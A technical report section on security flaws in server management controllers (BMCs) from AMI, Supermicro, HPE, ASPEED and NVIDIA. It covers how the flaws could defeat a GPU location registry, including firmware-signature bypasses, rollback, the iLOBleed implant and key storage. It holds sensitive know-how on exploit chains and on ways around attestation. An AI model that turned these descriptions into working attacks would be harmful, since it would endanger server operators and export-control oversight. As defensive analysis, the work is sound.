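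Moore also estimated how many devices an attacker could take over without credentials. Counting the new flaws as well as those already known raised the share from 2.0% to 22.9% of about 125,000 devices on the public internet, and from 8.3% to 29.2% inside company networks. These are estimates because his scanner identifies vulnerable devices without taking them over. His team used language models to read the firmware, processing 38 billion tokens in a month. Most of the leads were wrong, and Moore says checking them took the most effort.

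The IPMI 2.0 standard requires a BMC to answer a login request with a value computed from the account's password, before the person logging in has proved their identity. An attacker can then guess passwords offline until one matches. This weakness, CVE-2013-4786, has been known since 2013 and has no patch. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports a July scan in which two-thirds of 36,872 exposed IPMI interfaces gave out the value. Operators can avoid the problem by switching IPMI off and using only Redfish. A location scheme that required BMCs to be reachable from outside would also need to require operators to do this.

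### From an account to the BMC's own software

NVIDIA's offensive security team studied what an intruder can do after getting in by examining AMI firmware that runs in NVIDIA's own systems and those of other makers. Working from a copy of the firmware without source code, the team found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits. Moore credits the work to Tereshkin and Zabrocki, who presented it at the DEF CON security conference in 2023.

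One of these flaws let the team run its own code on the BMC without logging in, and others worked for anyone with an account. The BMC encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys with them, so the team could recover every username and password. Another function let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running BMC program.

The firmware lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years. The processor could run data as if it were code, and programs loaded at predictable addresses. NVIDIA found that without these protections, turning a memory error into control of the BMC was not difficult.

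From the BMC, the team then opened a command line on the host without a host password. It also confirmed by testing that it could turn off the host's secure boot, the start-up check that allows only approved software to run. AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers in parallel so its customers could act before AMI published its formal notices.

The BMC encrypted the passwords but also held everything needed to decrypt them. Anyone who could run code on the BMC could also recover an identity key stored this way.

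Supermicro, one of the largest builders of AI servers, disclosed two flaws of this type in 2026. It credits the first to Hoang Bui and the red team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. A red team attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses. The flaw is in the SMTP service, which sends email alerts from the BMC. Someone with administrator rights on the BMC could exploit the flaw to run commands on the underlying system, and could cause permanent damage. It scores 7.2, and Supermicro knew of no malicious use.

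Vulners' *CVE-2026-3820 Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability* lists one affected server model, the AS-2115HS-TNR. Supermicro's advisory lists fixed versions for 23 motherboards, but under the number of an earlier flaw, so it is unclear which boards CVE-2026-3820 affects. Supermicro was still testing the new firmware when it published the advisory.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-3821, is in SMASH, a command line for managing servers over a network. *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026), by the German server seller Thomas-Krenn, gives it a severity score of 8.8. Anyone with a valid login could use it to run code on the BMC.

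These two are part of a steady series. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Supermicro issued five advisories covering 12 flaws in its BMC firmware. The flaws include weaknesses in the check on new firmware images, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes these weaknesses. Advisories this frequent make it likely that any given version of the firmware contains a flaw nobody has reported yet, though they can also mean that researchers are looking hard and Supermicro is responding.

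### From the host to the BMC

An attacker can also reach the BMC through software running on the server's host. ASPEED makes the BMC chips in a large share of servers. In January 2019, Smith, Jeffery and Stanley disclosed that its AST2400 and AST2500 chips contained open bridges between the host and the BMC. According to *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), software on the host could use these bridges to read and write any address in the BMC's memory. The attack needed no BMC account and sent no traffic over the management network.

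OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) lists a severity score of 9.8, which fits only the unusual case where the BMC's serial console is connected to a network. Usually, the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. The bridges the attacker uses are part of the chip, so no update can remove them, but firmware can disable each one.

Moore reports that makers kept shipping affected parts for years. In *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities*, Supermicro promised further information about fixes. The same promise was still there in a copy from July 2026, seven and a half years after the disclosure.

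Some of this access is deliberate. Moore found that OpenBMC automatically gives BMC administrator rights, including the right to create accounts, to a host administrator who sends commands through the internal link. OpenBMC can filter these commands, but the operator has to turn the filter on. iLO 4 has a comparable feature that logs the host in without a password. These features make installation and repair easier, since technicians can reset a forgotten BMC password from the operating system.

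They also remove the separation between a company that rents out whole machines and its customers. The customer gets administrator rights on the host, and therefore on the BMC unless the company closes the link between the two. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a related problem in Ironic, software that clouds use to set up physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a machine could send commands directly to its BMC. If a rented server's BMC held the identity key, both the customer and the company might be able to reach it.

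### From the host BMC to the GPU tray

NVIDIA has disclosed two flaws that let an attacker move from the host BMC to the HMC on the GPU tray. The first, CVE-2024-0114, affects the eight-GPU Hopper board. An administrator of the host BMC could gain administrator access to the HMC, then run code there, alter its data or stop it working. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), a database entry with details supplied by NVIDIA, dates the flaw to March 2025 and scores it 8.1. It lists firmware 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 as affected and records that NVIDIA found the flaw internally.

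The second, CVE-2025-23337, has the same result on the GB200, GB300 and B300. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) dates it to September 2025 and scores it 6.7. The affected release was 0.8, a development version, for the GB300 and 0.6 for the B300, so NVIDIA probably caught the flaw in those products before many customers had them. For the GB200 it was 1.2. Both flaws are in the same category, an internal resource left open to debugging access, so a similar mistake appeared in two generations of hardware. Neither entry gives the date NVIDIA learned of its flaw, so the time to patch is unknown.

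The second flaw's lower score does not mean that it does less. Under the scoring rules, a flaw scores higher if the damage crosses from one component into another. NVIDIA counted the step from BMC to HMC as such a crossing for the Hopper board but not for the newer boards. If it had also done so for the newer boards, the standard formula would give the second flaw a score of 8.2.

In principle, an attacker could combine these flaws with those in host BMC firmware. An outsider could use AMI's login bypass to become administrator of an unpatched XD670's host BMC, then use CVE-2024-0114 to gain access to the HMC beside its eight GPUs. This is an inference from two separate disclosures, and the attack would fail if the operator had fixed either flaw.

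An intruder who controls the HMC still could not forge the signatures of the ERoTs and GPUs on the tray. A registry that relied on the host BMC's list of GPUs would lack this protection, because the host BMC gets its information about the tray from the HMC, and at this point the intruder controls both.

### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Most of the results above come from researchers testing their own equipment. The strongest official evidence of real attacks is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. CISA added AMI's CVE-2024-54085 on 25 June 2025, about three months after the fix. Moore calls it the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium staff searched the catalogue for "BMC", "MegaRAC" and "Redfish" and found no other entry. They say CISA validates outside reports before adding a flaw. An entry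 doesn't identify the attackers or victims, so it establishes that attacks happened but little about their scale.

Moore calls CVE-2017-12542 the most exploited flaw in iLO, HPE's controller, and dates its use by attackers to 2017 and 2018. He also lists the JungleSec ransomware of 2018 as a case in which criminals got in through BMCs, but does not tie it to a particular flaw. In 2021 researchers found iLOBleed, malware inside iLO 4 that could wipe the host's disks on command.

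Moore's scan may also contain indirect evidence of attacks. BMCs vulnerable to long-known flaws are rarer on the public internet than inside company networks, which he attributes to survivor bias, meaning that the weakest exposed machines have already dropped out. Decoys explain part of the gap, because about 22% of the public addresses that answered his scan were traps set by security researchers and others, and he left them in the total. Without them, the public rate for known flaws would be about 2.5%, still far below the 8.3% inside companies. With the new flaws included, the public rate would be about 29%, almost the same as inside. This pattern would be expected if attackers had already targeted the machines with known flaws, though operators who expose a BMC may also patch it more carefully.

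There is no sign that attackers have used the HMC flaws. CISA's assessments in both GCVE entries mark exploitation as "none", but CISA made them within two days of publication. OpenCVE (2025) still listed the Hopper flaw as outside CISA's catalogue in July 2026, and it lists the ASPEED flaw the same way.

A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, since NVIDIA points out that BMCs often run outside the systems that companies use to detect intrusions. The evidence is even weaker for export controls. CISA's catalogue depends on victims or investigators noticing an attack and reporting it, and an owner who attacks the BMC in its own server to mislead a regulator has no reason to report it.

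### When the owner is the adversary

Severity scores are based on the assumption that the owner is the victim. A flaw scores lower if the attacker must already be an administrator, because only a few people, chosen by the owner, have those rights. In a location check, however, the owner may have moved the GPUs, and the owner has administrator rights from the day the server arrives.

The scoring formula makes it possible to see how much this assumption matters. For a flaw whose damage stays within one component, version 3.1 of the standard calculates

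*score = impact + 8.22 × V × C × P × U*

and rounds up to one decimal place. *V* stands for the route of attack, *C* for its complexity, *P* for the rights the attacker needs beforehand, and *U* for whether another person has to take part. For Supermicro's SMTP flaw the impact is 5.87, *V* is 0.85, *C* is 0.77 and *U* is 0.85. *P* is 0.27 when the attacker needs administrator rights, which gives 7.2. It is 0.85 when the attacker needs none, and the score would then be 9.8. An owner needs nothing that it doesn't already have, so 9.8 is the better description of the flaw in a location check. The same change raises the Hopper HMC flaw from 8.1 to 9.2 and the later one from 6.7 to 8.4.

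The adjustment can also lower a flaw's importance. A login bypass gives the owner very little, however high its score, because the owner can already log in.

| Flaw | Score | Access needed | Result | What it adds for an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-12542, HPE iLO 4 | 9.8 | Network, no login | Code on the BMC | Code on the BMC |
| CVE-2021-39296, OpenBMC | 10.0 | Network, no login | BMC administrator | Nothing |
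| CVE-2024-54085, AMI MegaRAC | 10.0 | Network, no login | BMC administrator | Nothing |
| CVE-2019-6260, ASPEED chips | 9.8 | Administrator on the host | All of the BMC's memory | All of the BMC's memory |
| CVE-2026-3820, Supermicro SMTP | 7.2 | BMC administrator | Code on the BMC | Code on the BMC |
| CVE-2026-3821, Supermicro SMASH | 8.8 | BMC login | Code on the BMC | Code on the BMC |
| CVE-2024-0114, Hopper HGX | 8.1 | BMC administrator | HMC administrator | HMC administrator |
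| CVE-2025-23337, GB200, GB300, B300 | 6.7 | BMC administrator | HMC administrator | HMC administrator |

The two flaws scored 10.0 are the only ones in the table that would not help a dishonest owner. They still matter for a registry because an outsider could use them to cut off an honest operator's BMC, making a compliant server appear to have disappeared.

A patch protects a victim who installs it, but an owner who is the adversary can keep control of the BMC's software by staying on the vulnerable version. The registry would have to force the update by refusing attestations from old firmware. Doing so on the day a fix appeared would reject most honest operators too. IBM needed twelve weeks to produce a fix for its own servers, and two-thirds of the exposed iLO 4 controllers were still unpatched after eight months. A grace period long enough for honest operators would also give a dishonest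 owner months to exploit a published flaw.

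## Flaws that let altered firmware pass as genuine

An attacker who controls a running BMC often loses that control when the BMC restarts. To keep it, the attacker has to change the firmware in the BMC's flash memory, which manufacturers have built checks to prevent. Since 2018, researchers have bypassed those checks on HPE and Supermicro servers, and they bypassed Supermicro's again after each of two fixes. The altered firmware runs inside a genuine BMC, so it can answer a registry under the server's real identity.

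### How a BMC decides that firmware is genuine

A firmware update is a single file, called an image, that holds everything the BMC runs. On Supermicro boards, the image contains a bootloader (the small program that runs first), a kernel (the core of the operating system), a file system with the remaining programs, and areas for settings. The maker can't sign the settings because they change in use, so the image includes a list of its regions, with the position and size of each, that determines which ones the signature covers.

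The firmware already running on the BMC checks the new image. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes three steps that Supermicro's products have in common:

1. The BMC reads Supermicro's public key from its own flash memory and the signature from the new image.
2. It reads the list in the new image and computes one hash over all the signed regions, joined end to end.
3. It uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the hash, and installs the image if it does.

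For signed regions *R₁* to *Rₙ*, the hash is

*h = SHA-512(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ … ‖ Rₙ)*

where ‖ means "followed by". The signature is a very large number, *S*. The public key consists of two numbers, *N* and *e*, and the BMC accepts the image if

*Sᵉ mod N = h*

after padding *h* to the length of *N*, which is 4,096 bits. Neither formula includes the position of a region in flash. The signature therefore vouches for the contents of whichever regions the list names, and the check works only if those are the regions the BMC will run.

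An update check runs once and misses changes made another way, such as by rewriting the flash chip with a hardware programmer. Secure boot is meant to catch these changes every time the BMC starts. Permanent code in the BMC's processor checks the bootloader, the bootloader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks the programs. The permanent code and the key it relies on are the hardware root of trust, which no firmware update can change. In a DGX H100, a separate chip called the ERoT checks the BMC's firmware before the BMC starts.

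Each check can make up for a failure of the other only if both cover the whole image. The update check can also fail because the firmware that performs it may already be altered.

### Supermicro boards before signed updates

Some older boards did not authenticate their firmware. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) found that the BMC firmware on the X11SSL-CF, a motherboard from Supermicro's eleventh generation, had no signature. Update packages had checksums and some encryption, but the encryption key was in the firmware itself. A checksum catches a damaged download but not a deliberate change, because whoever makes the change can compute a new checksum. Chen and Oswald installed modified firmware through the board's ordinary update function, which a host administrator could use without a BMC login.

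Chen and Oswald then used the BMC to disturb the voltage of the server's CPU. Their target was SGX, an Intel feature that runs a program in a sealed part of the CPU that even the host's administrator can't read. The disturbance made the sealed program miscalculate, and a miscalculated RSA signature can reveal the private key used to make it. Of 253 tests over about nine hours, 194 produced an error and 66 revealed the test program's private key, which the BMC had never held. They attacked only CPUs, so the experiment doesn't show that an ERoT or a TPM would fail in the same way.

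SGX has its own attestation, a signed report on the sealed program. The report does not cover the BMC, which stores its firmware in a separate flash chip. A remote party could therefore have received a valid report from a server whose BMC was attacking the sealed program.

Supermicro received the findings in spring 2022 and replied that its twelfth generation already had secure boot and signed updates for the BMC. Chen and Oswald tested one such board, the X12DPi-NT6, and confirmed that it verified updates. They added that unknown flaws might remain in the update process, and less than three years later Supermicro disclosed such a flaw.

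### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team, who had also worked on the AMI flaws, found CVE-2024-10237. Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025, with fixes for boards from its X11 to X14 lines and several others, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure*. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-10237* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.2 because the attacker needs administrator rights.

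In July 2025, the firmware security company Binarly reported in *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* that the BMC did not check that the list it read was the one Supermicro had signed. An altered image could therefore include its own list, and the signature would still match while the BMC ran different code. Binarly found hundreds of affected products in its collection of Supermicro firmware. It also disclosed two memory errors in the code that inspects new images, which a malicious image could use to take over the BMC during inspection.

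Supermicro's fix restricted where regions could sit and which ones could count as signed. It still let an image supply a substitute list, and Ivanov of Binarly got a replacement bootloader past the check on the X12STW-F board. This bypass became CVE-2025-7937.

Binarly also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, on the X13SEM-F. On this board the list has a fixed position, and the code that checks it runs in isolation from the BMC's main operating system, but that code accepted whatever the list contained. According to Supermicro's documentation, the board has a hardware root of trust, yet Ivanov's modified kernel started normally because the start-up check covered only the bootloader.

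Supermicro disclosed both flaws in September 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported scores of 6.6 and 6.4, but Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* gives both a score of 7.2.

Neither fix was complete, as *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) explains. On the X12STW-F, Supermicro fixed the position of the list but removed the restrictions it had added in the first round, which led to CVE-2025-12006. On the X13SEM-F, the new check required the list to appear among the signed regions but did not confirm that the signature covered all of it. With this flaw, CVE-2025-12007, Ivanov's modified kernel again ran whether or not the root of trust was on.

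Binarly reported CVE-2025-12007 on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro disclosed it three months later, together with CVE-2025-12006. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* has about 40 entries for CVE-2025-12007 and about 80 for CVE-2025-12006, from the X11 line to X14 and H14. It lists motherboards, not complete servers, so the operator of a GPU server has to look up which board is inside. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of any flaw in the series.

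| Flaw | Disclosed | Board Binarly tested | What the check left out | Hardware root of trust | Could older versions be reinstalled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12DPG-OA6, X12STW-F | Whether the list was the signed one | Not reported | Not reported |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | Substitute lists | Not reported, but a replaced bootloader ran | Not reported |
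| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | Contents of the list | Bypassed | Yes |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | Contents of the list, after Supermicro removed earlier limits | Not reported, but a replaced bootloader ran | Not after the fix |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | Whether the signature covered the whole list | Bypassed | Yes, until the fix |

In the January 2026 firmware for both boards, neither the list nor the code it points to can be changed without changing the hash. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it closes the flaws, but he had a reservation about the X13SEM-F. Its new check runs in the BMC's main operating system instead of the isolated environment, so someone who already has full control of that operating system might be able to skip it. Supermicro's later SMTP flaw could again let altered firmware pass as genuine on a board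 of this type if the commands it allows run with full rights. This is an inference from two separate disclosures.

Supermicro scored all five flaws 7.2, using the same ratings as for the SMTP flaw, so for a server's owner the score would again be 9.8. The official record of CVE-2025-12007, which credits Binarly, also includes a score of 8.4 for an attacker with access to the machine itself and no prior rights, which is closer to an owner's position.

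### Reinstalling old firmware

A maker's signature on an old firmware release stays valid after researchers find a flaw in that release. Unless something prevents downgrades, anyone who can install firmware on the BMC can undo a patch by installing an older signed image.

In 2025 the X13SEM-F accepted older firmware. Ivanov replaced version 01.04.15 with 01.02.33. Binarly later found that the board's latest firmware at the time, which fixed CVE-2025-6198, still accepted version 01.03.47, where Binarly had discovered that flaw. An owner could therefore pass an inspection with up-to-date firmware, then return to the flawed version and use it to install altered firmware.

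Supermicro's *Security Center* lists a silicon root of trust and protection against such rollbacks for the X12, X13, H12 and H13 lines, but notes that some features may not apply to every product. On the X12STL-F, Binarly found the root of trust switched off, although the board's ASPEED chip supports it. A fixed list protected the board from CVE-2024-10237, but Binarly could still rewrite the flash chip by hand and run its own firmware. An outside attacker rarely gets the chance to do that, but an owner with the server in its own building does.

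Since January 2026, both the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F have rejected the old firmware versions that Ivanov tried, because those images place some regions where the new rules no longer allow them. Supermicro did not change its signing key, so the signatures on those images remain valid. Ivanov recommends replacing the key as well.

Ivanov also returned to an earlier Binarly finding that the X13SEM-F used test keys for its start-up check on parts of the image. Developers use test keys during development and guard them less carefully than the keys for released firmware. Supermicro had replied that additional code checks the image against the real keys. Ivanov answered that CVE-2025-6198 had just defeated a step of this kind, so each step has to be sound on its own.

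### HPE's iLO 5 and the end of the chain

HPE's controllers had the same kind of gap several years earlier. The iLO 4 checked firmware only during updates, not at start-up, according to the conference notes in *Zeronights 2018* (2018), and the update check contained memory errors. With the iLO 5, introduced in its Gen10 servers, HPE added a silicon root of trust and a chain of checks that begins in the iLO chip.

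*Turning your BMC into a revolving door* (Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2018), by the researchers who had worked on the iLO 4, presents a way around this protection. Airbus Seclab's *ilo4_toolbox* project page traces the chain of checks from the chip through the kernel to the image that holds the BMC's application programs. The flaw, CVE-2018-7113, was a logic error in the kernel's check of the application image. The team demonstrated it by installing firmware that displayed an altered greeting on the BMC's remote command line.

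GCVE's *CVE-2018-7113* (2018) describes a local bypass of the restrictions on firmware updates and lists every iLO 5 version before 1.37 as affected. HPE published its bulletin on 30 October 2018, three weeks before the talk. Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny (2021), in *HPE iLO 5 security*, called the flaw critical and noted that HPE began to encrypt its iLO 5 firmware in early 2020. Encryption makes firmware harder to study but does not show that it is genuine.

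In both the iLO 5 and the X13SEM-F, the hardware root of trust worked, but an altered component started because software later in the chain did not check it properly. A registry can conclude from a product sheet listing a "silicon root of trust" that the first check exists. But the programs that would sign for the server's identity, or ask another chip to sign, run at the end of the chain, so they also depend on the later checks.

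### An implant that faked its own updates

The best-known case of altered BMC firmware used in real attacks is iLOBleed, which Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, described on 28 December 2021. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the company had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which an unknown attacker hid inside the iLO to survive reinstallation of the server's operating system. The malware was disguised as a module of the iLO firmware.

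When an administrator tried to update an infected iLO, the malware blocked the update, displayed a simulated one, and then reported the new version number. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces the clue that exposed the malware, a login page that showed version 2.55 but had the style of version 2.30. HPE had redesigned the page by version 2.55, and the mismatch would not have appeared if the implant had copied the new design.

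Version 2.55 is newer than 2.53, the release that fixed CVE-2017-12542, so an administrator who trusted the display would have believed the server was safe from that flaw. A registry that relied on the version number reported by the BMC would have made the same error.

Nearly everything public about iLOBleed comes from Amnpardaz. SecurityWeek describes the discovery as the company's claim and reports that the malware's victims were in Iran, without further details. Security Affairs quotes Amnpardaz's belief that this was the first report of real-world malware in iLO firmware. HPE responded that the underlying flaw dated from 2017, that a patch had been available since then, and that iLO 5 was not affected, but it did not dispute that the implant existed.

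Amnpardaz and HPE disagreed about how far the problem went. In HPE Community's *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a contributor who said he worked for Amnpardaz wrote that the company had seen the attacks on fully patched servers, including Gen10 machines, which use the iLO 5. He added that it had found the persistent implant only in the iLO 4. Both statements can be true if attackers got into patched servers by some other means, such as a stolen password or a reinstalled old version, but the post contains too little evidence to tell.

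### What a signature proves about the firmware behind it

Altered firmware lets an owner misuse a BMC's identity key for as long as that firmware stays in flash. A registry would receive a false firmware report with a genuine signature and a valid certificate, and couldn't tell that the report was false. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it doesn't prevent this, because the altered firmware can use the chip to sign without extracting the key.

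A report signed with the right key is evidence about the firmware only if something other than that firmware produced it. In a DGX, the ERoT produces the report. If the BMC's flash held firmware altered as in the Supermicro case, the ERoT's fingerprint of it would not match any approved release. A false version number like iLOBleed's would not matter either, because the ERoT does not rely on the BMC to report which version it is running.

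Measurement protects only the parts of the flash it covers. The Supermicro flaws arose because the checking code took the list of parts to check from the image itself. A measuring chip that did the same would have the same flaw, so a registry would want the maker to state which parts of the flash the fingerprint covers and how the chip finds them. Settings differ from one server to the next, so they can't be checked against a published value, and malicious settings would pass unnoticed.

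NVIDIA lists such a chip for the host BMC of its own DGX H100, but when Supermicro builds a server around an HGX board, the host BMC depends on Supermicro's own protection. For such a server, a registry could get independent evidence about the firmware on the GPU tray but much less about the host BMC firmware that carries the messages.

### When flawed firmware has a valid signature

An ERoT can verify whether the BMC's flash contains a particular release, but it can't detect flaws in that release. A genuine image with a serious flaw passes the signature check, starts normally, and produces a fingerprint that matches the maker's published value.

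The fingerprint still helps against outdated releases. A BMC that reinstalls an old version can hide it when reporting on itself, but it can't change what the ERoT measures. The registry would receive the old release's fingerprint and could refuse it, as long as it keeps its own list of acceptable versions. Checking only the maker's signature would not be enough, since the maker signed every flawed release too. A list is also safer if a signing key leaks, because the fingerprint of an image signed with the stolen key would not be on it.

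The ERoT still can't detect a takeover that leaves the flash alone, as the last row of the table shows.

| What the BMC is running | Version the BMC reports | What the ERoT's measurement shows | Can a registry detect the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware in flash | Whatever the altered firmware returns | No match with any release | Yes |
| A genuine old release with a known flaw | Normally the true one, but an intruder can change it | The old release | Yes, if the registry has withdrawn approval |
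| The current release, taken over in memory | Whatever the intruder returns | The current release | No |

If firmware isn't independently measured, the update-check flaws are the serious ones, because they let an owner install altered firmware once and keep it indefinitely. Independent measurement reveals altered firmware at the next attestation, so the remaining concern is flaws that give control of a running BMC, such as those in Supermicro's SMTP and SMASH services. A registry could ask for a restart before each attestation to clear code that exists only in memory, but an owner who knows a working attack can repeat it as soon as the BMC is back up.

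## Where a BMC keeps its key, and when the key can be copied

An intruder who misuses a key inside a BMC needs that BMC to stay powered and connected, but a copied key works anywhere. An owner could put the copy on a small computer near the approved data centre, ship the server abroad, and have that computer answer the registry. The server would still pass a delay check, because the answers would come from near the approved site. One computer could also answer for a whole fleet. A private key of the kind NVIDIA's ERoTs use is 384 bits long, so the keys of 1,000 servers would fit into 48 kilobytes.

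How hard the key is to copy depends mainly on where the manufacturer put it. If the BMC's software can read the key, anyone who controls that software can copy it. If the key is in a component that signs on request and never releases it, an intruder also needs a flaw in that component to copy the key.

### A file in flash memory

The simplest design keeps the key as a file in the BMC's flash memory. The BMC loads the file to sign something, so any code running with full rights on the BMC can load it too. An ordinary administrator account isn't supposed to give that kind of access, but flaws in a BMC's web pages can. *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013), a review by the security company Rapid7, describes a flaw that appeared to let any account holder, whatever their rights, read any file on the BMC, including one that held all account passwords in plain text. An identity key stored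 the same way would have been just as easy to take.

The review also found two private keys in the firmware image. One protected the BMC's encrypted web pages and the other its SSH service, which provides a remote command line. Supermicro offered the firmware for download, so anyone could obtain both keys, and every board with that firmware started out with the same pair. Rapid7 warned that an attacker could use them to impersonate a BMC to its administrator or to decrypt recorded traffic. Users could replace the web key but not the SSH key. At the time, more than 35,000 Supermicro management interfaces were visible on the public internet, though some may not have run the version with these keys.

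Rapid7 told Supermicro about the keys on 22 August 2013 and published 76 days later, on the day Supermicro announced new firmware. Rapid7 could not determine whether the new version, SMT_X9_315, removed the keys. It probably did not, because Tenable's database entry *CVE-2013-3619* (2020) lists every X9 version before SMT_X9_317 as affected. Older X8 boards had the same problem. Ullrich (2013), in *Rapid7 Discloses IPMI Vulnerabilities*, called such keys typical of embedded systems.

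The keys in this image were shared across devices and protected connections, so no per-device identity key leaked. But the case shows why an identity key can't be part of a firmware image. A signature made with a shared key shows only that the signer has a board of that type or has downloaded its firmware. The maker has to write a different key into each BMC at the factory, or have each BMC generate its own.

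### Encrypted flash and the iLO 5 research

A maker can encrypt the key file and keep the decryption key inside the BMC's main chip, so someone who removes the flash chip and reads it gets only encrypted data. This protects less against an intruder on the running BMC, because the BMC has to decrypt the file to use it.

HPE's iLO 5 is a well-documented test of this idea, although HPE was protecting its firmware rather than an identity key. Gazet and colleagues worked out the whole chain of keys behind the firmware encryption that HPE introduced in 2020. Each update file is encrypted with a key that can be recovered only with a particular RSA private key. That private key is stored in the iLO's existing firmware, encrypted with a passphrase that the BMC computes from values in its main chip. The main application image has a second layer of encryption, and the chip's cryptographic coprocessor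 derives that key, also from values in the chip.

The team used older software flaws and a new one to read those values, then rebuilt the keys on their own computers. They found no flaw in HPE's method of deriving the keys, but it used no secret beyond what a certain area of the chip's memory contained, so anyone who could read that area could repeat the calculation elsewhere. The researchers aimed to release a tool that would let anyone decrypt HPE's updates. The goal was realistic because every iLO 5 has to open the same update file, so the keys that open it must be common to all of them. This is a second case of a shared secret, though it was better hidden than Supermicro's.

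The team also recovered the account passwords, which do differ from server to server. Unlike the iLO 4, the iLO 5 encrypts them, but it kept the key in a second file, much as AMI's firmware did. *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (Gazet, 2021), a conference summary of the same research, adds that the team's program, run from the host's operating system, could recover every account's password. HPE fixed the new flaw in March 2021, a month after the researchers reported it.

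Neither the paper's conclusions nor the conference summary reports the theft of a per-device identity key. The research may have come too early to test one. The team decrypted firmware version 2.33 or older, and HPE lists a "server identity capability" among the additions to its April 2021 user guide for the iLO 5. If HPE had protected the identity key in the same way as the passwords, the same access would have been enough to copy it.

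A security certificate for the BMC would not settle the question either. HPE's *iLO 5 Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), a document for a US government certification scheme, defines the certified module as the main chip plus separate flash, working memory and NVRAM (memory that keeps its contents without power). A key could therefore stay within the module without staying within one chip. A registry would have to ask the maker which part holds the private key and which software can read it.

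### One-time-programmable memory in the BMC's chip

Many chips include a small one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, which the maker can write once and never erase. A key stored there survives every firmware update and a swap of the flash chip.

ASPEED's AST2600, the successor to the AST2500, has such a memory. According to Patchew's *docs/system/arm/aspeed*, documentation for software that emulates ASPEED boards, the Secure Boot Controller manages this memory, which holds configuration, keys and data of the board maker's choice. The boot code in OpenBMC's *otp.c* divides the memory into regions for start-up settings, configuration and data, and names four types of key: RSA, AES, HMAC and "vault".

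The best-documented use of this memory is to check firmware. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, a design proposal, uses it to store the public keys that verify the first piece of start-up software. These keys don't need to be secret, but nobody should be able to change them. The proposal also requires makers to disable development keys, either in the OTP memory or through the board's wiring. It lets an owner switch to a different set of keys only if someone is physically present and the board has a TPM, which lets an outside party find out which keys are in use.

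An identity key is different because it has to stay secret. If a maker writes one into the data region and ordinary BMC software does the signing, that software must read the key, so an intruder who controls the software can read it too. Some chips avoid this. Microchip's *OTP Features for Secure Boot Mode* describes a processor that carries keys from OTP memory over a separate internal connection and lets the maker hide individual entries from software. Whether someone could copy a key from an AST2600's OTP memory depends on which region the maker used and which protections it switched on, so a registry needs to know more than that the key is in OTP memory.

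Replacing a key is also awkward. The *Programmer's Guide* for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, explains that writing to the same location twice may damage the memory, so the chip blocks it. A maker can add a new key only if it has left room for one, and can retire the old key inside the chip only if the chip can mark entries invalid, as Microchip's can.

### Chips that sign without releasing the key

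A TPM on the BMC's bus, which would be a separate chip from the host's TPM, holds the key so that the BMC cannot read it. *Looking Forward*, from TianoCore, the project behind much of the open-source start-up firmware for PCs and servers, notes that a BMC may have its own TPM and its own measured start-up. The TPM keeps separate registers for fingerprints of the BMC's bootloader, operating system and settings.

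Code on the BMC can still request any number of signatures. The key remains usable after a firmware update unless its creator has set the TPM to allow its use only when the registers hold certain values. With that restriction, altered firmware can't use the key, and even a genuine update needs fresh authorisation. An intruder who takes over the BMC after it has started normally gets past the restriction because the registers already hold the right values.

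An ERoT works on the same principle but has a narrower job, signing measurements it has made itself. NVIDIA, describing its own design, states that the identity keys in the GB200 switch tray are known and accessible only to the part that attests.

The Open Compute Project's draft *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021) allows either a dedicated chip or the BMC to serve as the root of trust for a whole server. A BMC in that role has to meet the same rigorous security principles as the dedicated chip. Otherwise it should only carry messages. If a BMC collects measurements for a separate root-of-trust chip, that chip has to check that they are fresh. Given the flaws of the past decade, few BMCs would qualify as the root of trust.

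### Keys derived at each start

A chip can also avoid storing the signing key by recomputing it at every start from a secret unique to the device and a fingerprint of the firmware (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, *MJOLNIR*, 2026). The standard for this method is DICE, which TianoCore describes as a way for small devices without a full TPM to attest.

The starting point is a random number fixed in the hardware, the unique device secret (*UDS*). Permanent code in the chip measures the first piece of firmware, *L₁*, and computes

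*K₁ = F(UDS, H(L₁))*

where *H* is a hash function and *F* a function that nobody can run backwards. The hardware then blocks access to *UDS* until the next restart. The first piece of firmware starts with *K₁*, measures the next piece, *L₂*, and computes *K₂ = F(K₁, H(L₂))*. Each stage can turn its own secret into a pair of signing keys. The same device with the same firmware always arrives at the same keys, while a change of one bit in *L₁* gives a completely different *K₁* and therefore a different *K₂*.

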